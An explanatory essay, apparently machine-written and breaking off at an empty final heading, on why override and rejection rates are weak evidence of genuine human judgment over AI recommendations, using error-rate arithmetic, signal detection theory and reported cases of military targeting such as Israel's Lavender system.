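# Override and rejection rates as evidence of human judgment over AI recommendations

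## What an override is and why people count them

Many organisations now show a person a computer's recommendation before anyone acts on it. For example, a judge sees a risk score before deciding on bail, and a military commander sees a list of proposed targets. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. Software usually logs these decisions, so anyone with the log can calculate the share of recommendations that people override. Regulators, critics and the organisations themselves use that share as evidence of whether human judgment affects the outcome.

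An override rate is easier to compute than to interpret, because the same rate can result from careful review or from no review. Suppose that two headquarters, North and South, each receive 100 targets from a machine and approve 99. Officers in North open every file, compare the imagery with other intelligence, and reject one target because the evidence does not support it. Officers in South open no files and reject one target because no aircraft is free that night. Both logs show 99 approvals and one rejection, so a reader who has only the logs cannot tell which headquarters reviewed its targets.

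### Overrides and denominators

A decision aid is a system that recommends an action or classification, which a person must accept, modify or reject. The recommendation is the particular output, such as "strike this building", "release this defendant" or "no bleeding on this scan". A person accepts a recommendation by letting it stand, rejects it by refusing it, and modifies it by changing part of it, as when a commander approves the target but picks a smaller weapon or a different hour. An override is any rejection or modification. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, similarly describes override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output.

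Some people who quote a rate don't count modifications, which can change the figure a lot. If North's commander changed the weapon or the timing on 12 of the 99 approved targets, North's override rate is 13% with modifications included, but its rejection rate is still 1%.

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that reached the reviewer, so it depends on who counts as the reviewer. Suppose a system produces 1,000 candidate targets in a day. Software drops 600 of them for low confidence before anyone sees them. Analysts reject 300 of the other 400, and the commander rejects one of the remaining 100. The commander's override rate is 1%, but people rejected 301 of the 400 recommendations that anyone saw, or about 75%. Human rejections were about 30% of everything the system produced. A critic could accurately quote the 1% and a spokesman the 75%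 for the same day.

"Reached the reviewer" could mean that the reviewer received a recommendation or that she read the file behind it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at employers who use automated recruitment tools. *Meaningful human involvement*, published by the ICO, includes a case in which a tool scores each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. In a made-up example with 200 applicants, 40 of them green, she reads the green files, rejects ten, and follows the colour for the other 160. She has overridden the tool in 25% of the files she read and in 5% of all files. The overall rate doesn't show that all her overrides were among the greens and none were among the reds, where the ICO finds that she rubber-stamped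 the rejections.

People still count overrides partly because the law in several places depends on whether a human had a real part in the decision, and an override is the most visible sign of that. The ICO asks whether a person can exercise real influence over a decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, or simply applies what the system produced. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists "override frequency" and the error detection rate as possible performance indicators for oversight in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist also warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly is deficient and should not go into production. A high override rate may therefore reflect good reviewing or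 a poor system, so the EDPS is right to want an error detection rate as well.

### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

Rubber-stamping is approval that the reviewer would have given whatever the recommendation's merits. South rubber-stamps. North does not, although it approves just as often.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) for the concept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly, as relying too heavily on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag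 it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that experts and novices alike make both kinds of error, and that training alone does not prevent them.

Only errors of commission can appear in an override log. If the machine never flagged the ambulance parked beside the target, there was no recommendation about the ambulance to override.

Automation bias is a habit of mind that may lead to rubber-stamping, though people often use the two terms as synonyms. Rubber-stamping can also have other causes. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that operators may decline to override because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. An officer with 40 files and 20 minutes might sign them all while trusting the machine very little. Conversely, someone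 with a strong automation bias may still stop at a gross error, in which case their approvals were not quite unconditional.

A record of agreement is also not enough to show that automation bias occurred. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, coded a response as automation bias when the participant followed incorrect advice. This was possible because the experimenters knew which advice was incorrect, information that a headquarters log does not contain.

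### What "genuine judgment" means

In the sense that matters for override rates, a reviewer exercises genuine judgment if they would have decided differently had the recommendation been wrong in a way they could discover.

The idea comes from philosophy. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out conditions for humans to have the kind of control over a machine that makes them responsible for what it does. Being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person's whole task might be to push a button when a light comes on. One of the conditions is "tracking", which the paper takes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person with a true belief knows it only if they would not believe it if it were false and would believe it if it were true.

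They illustrate the gap with a tennis match. A viewer watching a Wimbledon final sees that Federer is about to beat Nadal and goes to make coffee. When he returns, Federer is serving for the match, so he switches off, believing that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Federer goes on to win this year's final after play resumes. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but he would have held it just as firmly if Federer had lost. South is in a similar position, with less excuse. All 99 of the targets it approved may have been lawful and accurate, but it would have approved them even if they had not been.

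For a reviewer, the two conditionals are that the reviewer would override the recommendation if it were wrong and would accept it if it were right. The second is needed because a reviewer who rejects everything never lets an error through but exercises no judgment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that no real method tracks the world perfectly, so somebody has to set a threshold for how much reliability is enough for the purpose. Their account is broader than the use made of it here. They apply tracking to the whole arrangement of people and machines, and the human whose reasons count may be a designer or a legislator as well as the operator. But the core of their account also applies to a single reviewer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that core by defining tracking a reason as behaving in a way that would have changed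 had the reason changed.

This means that genuine judgment depends on what officers would have done in cases that did not occur. North's officers are disposed to catch bad targets, but nothing they do will show this on a day when every target is good. If all 99 approved targets were sound, North and South would have handled every approval in the log the same way. If some were unsound, the log does contain evidence of judgment, but only a reader who knows which ones were unsound can use it. The approval rate is only indirect evidence of judgment, because it depends on both how often the aid errs and how often the reviewer notices.

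Rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, for the same reason. South rejected a target for reasons unrelated to its merits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to separate wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Similarly, an officer who turns down every target with a confidence score under 80% will produce a respectable override rate without having looked at any of the targets.

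Without the words "in a way the reviewer could discover", the definition would require reviewers to be omniscient. But those words also let a reviewer who can't discover any errors pass the test trivially. Anyone who applies the definition therefore also has to ask which errors a person in the reviewer's role could find with the information and time available. If the reviewer could find hardly any of the errors that matter, their judgment may be genuine and still not protect anyone.

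### Three readings of a near-zero rate

Critics of AI-assisted targeting take near-total approval as a sign that approval has become a formality. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a 2026 hearing of the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Military Times reported. She doubted that a person supervising several AI-enabled systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before harm occurs, and she cited Ukraine, where AI has cut decision times from hours to minutes. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published in the defence publication War on the Rocks, likewise argues that AI reaches a verdict faster than anyone can question it, so allied governments should redesign oversight now, before they fully integrate these systems.

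The critics' case rests on speed and workload, which are good reasons to expect rubber-stamping. *LAAF* summarises a literature that has repeatedly found review becoming a formality when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads fluently. But this doesn't show that rubber-stamping happened in a given case. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA was more careful at the hearing, warning that compressed timelines make it difficult to determine whether meaningful human discernment took place before a strike. A low override rate does not provide the evidence needed to determine this.

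Armed forces say that a human decides every strike. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reported for CNN that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official added that the operator and the commanders above him, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. On this view, a low override rate is not a concern, because commanders reviewed the nominations and agreed with them, though they were free to refuse.

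This may well be correct as a statement about authority, but it would be equally correct of South, where a human also made all 100 decisions. The armed forces can treat authority as evidence of judgment only if they also assume that commanders agreed because the nominations were good. That assumption is not far-fetched, since analysts may have removed the weak candidates before the commander saw the list, and a system fit for use should need few corrections, as the EDPS checklist implies. But it is an assumption about the accuracy of the targets, which Hegseth's assurance that humans decide does not address.

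Both sides tend to overlook the possibility that a diligent reviewer has no means of telling good recommendations from bad. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things that an effective overseer must have: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, enough knowledge of the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. An officer may have the authority to stop a strike, a clear head and good intentions, and lack only the knowledge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the knowledge requirement into three parts: the relevant cues have to be available to the overseer, who has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Effort helps with noticing and perhaps with interpreting, but it can't supply a cue that is missing from the file.

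The US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 shows how this could happen, with or without AI. According to Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, the school's site was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Lyngaas wrote that the commander who approved the strike had probably received bad information, and that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any part in the error. If the commander's file still showed a military compound, the commander could have read all of it and still approved the strike.

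Some writers treat this case as rubber-stamping. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for any arrangement in which the reviewer lacks the time, evidence, expertise or authority to exercise independent judgment. The shared label is fair in that an error harms its victims either way, but the remedies differ. Officers who approve without looking need fewer files, more time, or a superior who notices. More time with the same stale imagery would not help officers who look but cannot tell whether the recommendation is right, because they need better intelligence.

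At the same hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked to what extent the Pentagon was tracking and verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. If nearly all the approved targets proved correct, the armed forces' premise would hold, but that would not show what the reviewers would have done with a bad target. If many proved wrong, the approvals failed as a safeguard, and the next question would be what information the reviewers had when they signed.

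## What an override rate can show once the error rate is known

Feldstein was right to ask about the accuracy of the strikes, because knowing how often the aid errs makes it possible to partly separate the reviewer's behaviour from the quality of the recommendations. A low override rate can then prove that review failed, though in some cases it still proves nothing.

### Three quantities behind one rate

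Suppose a reviewer receives 10,000 recommendations, and suppose for now that everyone agrees which of them are wrong. The aid error rate, e, is the share that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of the wrong ones that she overrides, and the false-rejection rate, f, is the share of the correct ones that she overrides. Every override falls on either a wrong recommendation or a correct one, so the override rate r is

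r = e × c + (1 − e) × f

If e is 10%, 1,000 of the 10,000 recommendations she reviews are wrong and 9,000 are correct. Suppose she overrides 30% of the wrong ones (300) and 1% of the correct ones (90). The log shows only the total of 390 overrides, which is an override rate of 3.9%. Her override precision (the share of overrides in which the recommendation was wrong) is 300 in 390, or 77%.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, since some people who test positive are healthy. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review a 1978 method for estimating the share of people who are ill from the share who test positive. In this setting, the reviewer is the test, a wrong recommendation is the disease and an override is a positive result. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*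 starts from the same equation and adds the formula for a test's positive predictive value, which here is override precision, e × c / r.

Solving the equation for the error rate gives e = (r − f) / (c − f). As Edwards and colleagues point out, this fails when c equals f, because the observed rate is then the same whatever the true error rate. This is the case for South's officers, who rejected targets for a reason unrelated to the targets' merits. Their override rate would still be 1% if every target on the list were wrong.

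Even when c and f differ, a small mistake about f can greatly change the estimate of e if overrides are rare. Suppose r is 2% and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. If she never rejects a correct recommendation, e must be 2.5%, but if she rejects 2% of them, e must be zero. Edwards and colleagues describe a real example from a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the study that measured the test's false positives included only 32 people without HIV.

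Each of these made-up reviewers has an override rate of 2%:

| Situation | e | c | f | Errors accepted per 10,000 | Override precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect review of a good aid | 2% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Fair review of a good aid | 2% | 51% | 1% | 98 | 51% |
| Random rejection, good aid | 2% | 2% | 2% | 196 | 2% |
| Timid review of a poor aid | 10% | 20% | 0% | 800 | 100% |
| Random rejection, poor aid | 10% | 2% | 2% | 980 | 10% |
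| Needless rejection, perfect aid | 0% | – | 2% | 0 | 0% |

The number of accepted errors runs from none to 980 without any change in the rate.

Checking whether overrides were correct doesn't show how many errors a reviewer accepted either. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how companies use AI, reports that researchers in organisational behaviour have converged on override rate and override accuracy as core indicators of calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how good the system is. If accuracy means override precision, the share of overrides that were correct, then the perfect reviewer and the timid one both have a rate of 2% and an accuracy of 100%, even though the timid one accepts 800 errors and the perfect one accepts none. Telling them apart requires checking the recommendations they approved. Many organisations can't even calculate the override rate because,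 as *Adoption Telemetry* notes, counting an override means linking a person's later action to an earlier output, and production systems often don't record that link.

### What a low rate rules out

A reviewer catches an error by overriding it, so the errors she catches cannot outnumber her overrides. If e is the error rate, c is the share of errors she catches, and r is her override rate, then e × c is at most r, so c is at most r / e. The errors she accepts make up e − e × c of all recommendations, which is at least e − r.

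If an aid errs 10% of the time and a reviewer overrides 1% of its recommendations, then out of 10,000 recommendations, 1,000 are wrong and she overrides 100. Even if all 100 overrides were of wrong recommendations, she accepted the other 900 errors. So accepted errors are at least 9% of all recommendations, and she caught at most a tenth of the errors. These limits hold regardless of how long she spent on each file or how sincerely she believes she reviewed them all.

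So critics of near-total approval have a very strong argument whenever they can show that the error rate e is high. The bound then shows that review failed to stop most errors, but it doesn't show why review failed.

When e is no larger than r, the bound does not limit the catch rate. With an error rate of 1% and an override rate of 2%, the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%. However, a reviewer who overrides more recommendations than are wrong must be rejecting correct ones, and the gap between the two rates is the minimum share she wrongly rejects. If she overrides 30% of recommendations and only 5% are wrong, at least 25% of all recommendations are correct ones that she rejects.

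The error rate, like the override rate, must cover only the recommendations that reached the reviewer. If analysts had already removed most of the bad candidates, a critic who used the error rate of the raw output would blame the commander for missing errors that were never on the list. A critic should also use the low end of any range. If auditors estimate that e is between 4% and 10%, an override rate of 1% supports the claim that the reviewer caught at most a quarter of the errors. The stronger claim that the reviewer caught at most a tenth would need a better estimate of e.

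The identity also makes e, c and f look independent, but in practice a person may well catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

### No rejections in 500 cases

A record with no rejections at all looks like the clearest sign of rubber-stamping. How clear it is depends almost entirely on e.

If each recommendation has the same chance r of being overridden, and the cases are independent, the chance of no overrides in n cases is (1 − r)^n. A perfect reviewer overrides only the wrong recommendations, and all of them, so her r equals the aid's error rate, e. If the aid errs once in a thousand cases, she has a 0.999^500, or 61%, chance of overriding nothing in 500 cases. She would need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of at least one override. If the aid errs 1% of the time, the chance of no overrides in 500 cases falls to about 0.7%. At 10%, it is about 10^−23, which is effectively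 zero.

A person who approves everything will produce the clean record with certainty. Suppose an inspector thinks beforehand that the reviewer is equally likely to be perfect or to approve everything. After 500 approvals of the one-in-a-thousand aid, the inspector should put the chance of blanket approval at 62%, up from 50%, which is hardly grounds for an accusation. With the 1% aid the same record should move the inspector to more than 99%. (A real inspector would also consider reviewers between the two extremes.)

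Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give a formula for the highest rate consistent with a count of zero. They had in mind small drug trials where doctors are tempted to call a drug harmless because no patient had a particular side effect. If the event never occurs in n cases, the upper limit on its true rate is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. For 500 cases and an α of 5%, the limit is 0.6%. So a reviewer with no rejections in 500 cases probably has an underlying override rate below 0.6%, which would mean she catches fewer than 6% of errors if the error rate e is 10%. If e is 0.1%, the same limit places no restriction on her catch rate.

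Independence is a strong assumption. Carter and Woolson could reasonably make it about patients, but recommendations that draw on the same out-of-date database may all be wrong together. Suppose the 500 cases come in ten batches of 50, and each batch independently has a 10% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely correct. The long-run error rate is still 10%, but there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten batches are correct and a perfect reviewer rejects nothing. The long-run error rate is therefore a poor guide to the number of errors in a short record. If auditors examine these 500 cases and find 50 wrong, they can tell without calculating any probabilities that a reviewer who rejected nothing accepted all 50.

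### Skill and cost

If a reviewer rejects recommendations on slighter suspicion, she will catch more errors but also throw out more good recommendations, so her catch rate and her false-rejection rate will both rise. Signal detection theory separates how much suspicion she requires from her ability to detect errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it for people who supervise AI. They distinguish sensitivity, how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, how readily she reports an error given the evidence she perceives.

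Suppose that reading a file leaves the reviewer with a level of suspicion that could be scored. Her scores for correct recommendations follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Her scores for wrong ones follow the same curve shifted to the right, and the size of the shift is her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"). At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and she can't tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. At d′ = 1 the curves still overlap heavily, but if she saw one wrong and one correct recommendation side by side, she would pick out the wrong one about 76% of the time.

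She overrides when her suspicion passes some threshold. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, give the standard formula for the best threshold. Applied to overrides, she should reject a recommendation when the evidence in front of her is more than β times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a correct one, where

β = (1 − e) / e × (cost of a wrong rejection) / (cost of a missed error)

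Let e be 2% and d′ be 1, and let both mistakes cost the same. Then β is 98 / 2, or 49. The aid starts with odds of 49 to 1 in its favour, and she should reject only on evidence strong enough to overturn them. For these bell curves the likelihood ratio at suspicion x is exp(x − 0.5), which reaches 49 at x = 4.39. A correct recommendation looks that suspicious about 5.6 times in a million and a wrong one about 347 times in a million. The identity then gives

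r = 0.02 × 0.000347 + 0.98 × 0.0000056 ≈ 0.0000125

or about one override in 80,000 cases. This reviewer reads every file and makes the best possible use of what she finds. Her log is still almost indistinguishable from that of someone who signs without reading, and so are her results, since she catches about one error in 2,900.

Suppose a missed error is 49 times as bad as a wrong rejection, which might be about right if the error kills someone and the rejection only causes a delay. The 49s cancel and β falls to 1, so she should override whenever the file looks more like a wrong recommendation than a correct one, which puts the threshold at x = 0.5. She catches 69% of errors and rejects 31% of correct recommendations. Her override rate is 32%, but only about 4% of her overrides reject a wrong recommendation.

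The ideal reviewer here does better than approving everything, even though 96% of her rejections are mistaken. A wrong rejection counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed error as 49. Over 10,000 recommendations, approving everything lets 200 errors through, for 9,800 units of harm. The reviewer misses about 62 errors and wrongly rejects about 3,024 recommendations, for a total of about 6,050 units, which is 38% less.

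The next table shows the same calculation for a much more skilled reviewer (d′ = 3) and adds a middle case in which a missed error counts ten times as much as a wrong rejection. The aid's error rate is 2% throughout.

| Sensitivity | Missed error costs | Override rate | Catch rate | Override precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | the same | 0.001% | 0.03% | 56% |
| d′ = 1 | 10 times as much | 2.1% | 14% | 13% |
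| d′ = 1 | 49 times as much | 32% | 69% | 4% |
| d′ = 3 | the same | 1.4% | 58% | 82% |
| d′ = 3 | 10 times as much | 3.7% | 83% | 45% |
| d′ = 3 | 49 times as much | 8.4% | 93% | 22% |

Whether better reviewers override more or less often depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Greater skill raises the override rate when missing an error and rejecting a good recommendation are equally harmful, because the better reviewer more often sees evidence strong enough to act on. It lowers the rate when missing an error is much more harmful, because she no longer has to reject so many good recommendations to be safe. The less skilled reviewer in the middle case misses 86% of the errors, even though she overrides at almost exactly the aid's error rate, which might reassure an auditor.

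The override rate therefore reflects skill and also the consequences the reviewer takes into account, which may differ from the consequences for everyone else. Douer and Meyer describe bank employees whose decisions about whether to act on fraud alerts depend partly on fear for their standing and their supervisor's trust. Similarly, an officer who must justify every rejection in writing, but no approvals, has a personal reason to avoid rejecting. If his commander dropped the requirement, his override rate might rise immediately with no change in his ability to spot a bad target.

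The design of the aid may also move the threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no help, some received a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present than people without help did, but sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Those who explored the evidence had about the same threshold as those without help. The participants were lay people who each did 20 trials of a word puzzle, and the threshold was for finding a theme, not for rejecting advice. Still, the study shows that an interface can change how people decide without a significant change in their accuracy.

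### How well people tell good advice from bad

A sensitivity of 1 is not far from what researchers find, though it may sound low for a trained professional. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. In about a third of cases, the person's own answer differed from the AI's. In those cases, people stuck to their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong and 66% of the time when it was right.

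Putting those averages into the identity gives rough estimates for all cases combined, assuming, as Berger and colleagues do in their model, that people who already agree with the AI don't change their minds. The override rate is about 24%, almost the same as the AI's error rate of 23%. Fewer than half of the overrides rejected wrong advice, and people caught about 45% of the errors. The corresponding d′ is about 0.8.

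The paper mainly tested another arrangement, in which the person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. In those disagreements, the second person rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the AI's answer as advice. The arrangement was still about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall, because the second person was also much more likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right. An arrangement can catch fewer errors and still produce more correct decisions when the AI is usually right and missed errors and wrong rejections count equally. On the paper's averages, the advantage would disappear if a missed error counted more than roughly three times as much as a wrong rejection.

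These results bear on a proposal to treat overrides as expert judgments that an AI system can learn from. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) notes that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study, and disputes the usual view that this shows system failure. The paper argues that a clinician who weighs a recommendation and acts differently has expressed an expert preference, much like the human ratings that developers use to train language models. That is plausible, but a preference against a recommendation does not show that the recommendation was wrong. Although the reviewer who overrides 32% of cases is acting sensibly, a system that labeled every recommendation she overrode as false would mislabel 96% of them. The proposal is safer where later outcomes can be observed, as the paper says they can in clinical care, because developers can then check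 the preference against what happened to the patient.

The main thing that could raise a reviewer's sensitivity is information that the system lacks. If she sees only the data that the system has already used, she can improve on it only by reading those data better, perhaps by noticing an absurdity that it cannot recognise. Douer and Meyer assume in their model that the human and the system each observe a different, uncorrelated property of the situation, which gives the human something to add. In one of their examples, the system is the better detector, with a d′ of 2.0 against the human's 1.5. It reports a signal, and based on that report alone, the chance of a real signal is 72%. But the human's own observation points so strongly the other way that the combined chance is only 8%, so overriding the system is reasonable.

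College advisers, for example, learn about students' interests, struggles and personalities in regular meetings, while the algorithm they work with has only administrative records (*Discretion in the Loop*, 2025). *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) offers a way to test whether experts actually use information missing from an algorithm's data, and tries it on emergency-room doctors deciding whom to admit to hospital. The paper warns against simply asking whether the doctors beat the algorithm. People rarely do, and someone who is less accurate overall may still know things that the algorithm does not. That knowledge matters in review because the reviewer needs to be right mainly in the cases that the machine gets wrong.

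### What counts as a wrong recommendation

All of these calculations need a value for e, which depends on what people mean by "wrong". A recommendation to strike a building may be factually wrong, because the building is a clinic, not a depot. It may be unlawful, because the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Or it may be accurate and lawful but unwise, because the strike would wreck a ceasefire to destroy a few crates of ammunition.

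Suppose a commander receives 1,000 recommended targets and rejects ten. Suppose also that 40 of the 1,000 are factually wrong, 5 are unlawful and 100 are unwise. By the factual standard, the error rate e is 4%, so the commander caught at most a quarter of the errors and accepted at least 30. By the standard of wisdom, e is 10%, and the commander caught at most a tenth. By the legal standard, e is 0.5%, which is below the override rate, so the commander may have caught anywhere from none to all five of the unlawful targets. A military lawyer and a diplomat could therefore read the same log and disagree about how well review worked, and neither would be mistaken. The same problem arises with fairness. As Langer and colleagues point out, nobody can measure how well people detect unfair outputs without first choosing a standard of fairness.

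The answer also depends on when one asks, because investigators who visit a site after a strike may know things that nobody knew before it. The law of armed conflict judges a commander on what was known at the time. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, writes that duties under this law depend on context, including the information and resources available when the commander acted, and that rocket attacks that destroy civilian housing are not always indiscriminate. Lawyers trace the principle to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose forces devastated the Norwegian region of Finnmark as they retreated, because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing them. After the Second World War, an American tribunal acquitted him of the charge concerning this destruction. Articles of War's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* quotes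 the tribunal's finding that "the conditions, as they appeared to the defendant at the time" could justify his decision.

The hindsight error rate counts every recommendation that turned out to be wrong, so it is the rate to use when estimating how much harm got past review. The discoverable error rate counts only the errors a reviewer could have found, so it is the rate to use when assessing genuine judgment. In Douer and Meyer's example, there really was a signal and the override caused a loss, but they still call the decision entirely reasonable, because anyone who decides well on those odds will lose 8% of the time. Similarly, suppose that 10% of an aid's recommendations prove wrong in hindsight, but only a tenth of those errors left any trace in the file. The discoverable error rate is then 1%, and a reviewer who overrides 1% of recommendations may have caught every error she could have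 caught, even though at least nine in ten of the wrong recommendations went through.

A reviewer's defenders can abuse this allowance by claiming afterwards that she could not have discovered an error. Only a record of the information she had when she decided can settle whether that is true. Articles of War makes a similar criticism of the judges in the Rendulic case, who accepted that the danger seemed real to Rendulic without examining how his view of it varied by place and over time.

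## Military targeting: what is reported about human approval

To judge how well officers review a machine's targets, an outsider needs the override rate, the error rate and a record of what the officers could see when they decided. The main published accounts of the two best-known targeting systems, Israel's Lavender and the US military's Maven Smart System, give partial information about errors and what officers could see, but no override rate. Neither *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), the investigation that made the Israeli system public, nor the reply from the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gives an approval or rejection percentage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives none for the American system.

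These accounts describe what approvers checked and how long they took. They also include some accuracy figures, strike counts, and a few errors that people traced afterwards.

### Lavender

Abraham, an Israeli journalist, based his April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, whom he identifies only by initials. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, noted that Fortune could not verify their accounts.

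According to these officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army trained it on data about known members, and it searched the population for people with similar features, such as patterns of communication. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held about 37,000 people, most of them junior.

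In earlier wars, an Israeli officer who wanted to put someone on a target list had to confirm that the person was a senior militant and find out where he lived and when he was at home. The army could do that for a few dozen commanders, but after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 it decided to target members of any rank, and there were too many of them for the old procedure. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by the AI system Lavender and found that 90% belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why it had picked someone.

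A senior officer, "B.", told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked that the target was male, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he added nothing as a human apart from a stamp of approval. At his pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts.

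B.'s approvals were very close to rubber-stamping, but he would have stopped if the target was a woman. The officers' check of the target's sex could not catch cases where the target was the wrong man, which by B.'s account made up most of Lavender's errors. In these cases, a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else, and the army bombed the person who now had it.

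Some of these errors could probably have been caught. An officer who spent an hour with the raw intelligence might have noticed that a phone had changed hands, though another source warned that people in Gaza swapped phones so often that nobody could fully trust the link between a number and a person. The officers Abraham describes had approval to skip the raw intelligence, so they differed from a diligent reviewer who checks it and finds no clue.

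Some sources defended this. One said that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time, and that in war you accept the margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. On this view, the army exercised its judgment once, when it checked the sample and decided 90% accuracy was good enough, and it never meant the later approvals to find errors.

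The argument has some force, because a careful check of a few hundred cases is better evidence of accuracy than a glance at 37,000. But accepting a 10% error rate also meant letting through misidentified people whom nobody would look for. A sample also goes out of date when the selection criteria change. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system started to bring up police and civil defence workers. Another officer said he once added about 1,200 names, on his own initiative, to the software that tracked when targets came home, because the pace of strikes had dropped. These officers were using their discretion to produce more targets, and a count of rejections would not include those decisions.

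The army also gave up one way of noticing that accuracy had fallen. In earlier Gaza wars, intelligence staff followed up each assassination, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls, to find out whether the target had died and who had died with him. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this step for the junior targets that Lavender marked, and officers moved on once they heard that a building had been hit.

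### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF contradicted much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said its directives require analysts to independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the IDF's further restrictions. It also said its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for every target.

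The two sides disagree about what officers did and about what would count as an override. If Lavender is only a database, an entry in it is not a recommendation, and an analyst who does not act on a name has not overridden anything. If officers had to treat an entry as an order, as Abraham's sources said, each of the 37,000 entries was a recommendation. The same conduct could produce very different override rates under the two descriptions.

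The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The IDF described what its directives require, and Abraham's sources described what they did. Both accounts of the examination could be accurate if officers ignored the directives or thought that confirming the target's sex satisfied them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The IDF could do a lot to settle the matter by publishing how many names its analysts rejected and why. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concedes that outsiders can't fully test the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

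Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. If correct, this finding is a reason to expect a high error rate, but it doesn't show how closely analysts examined the tools' output.

### What rejecting 1% could have achieved

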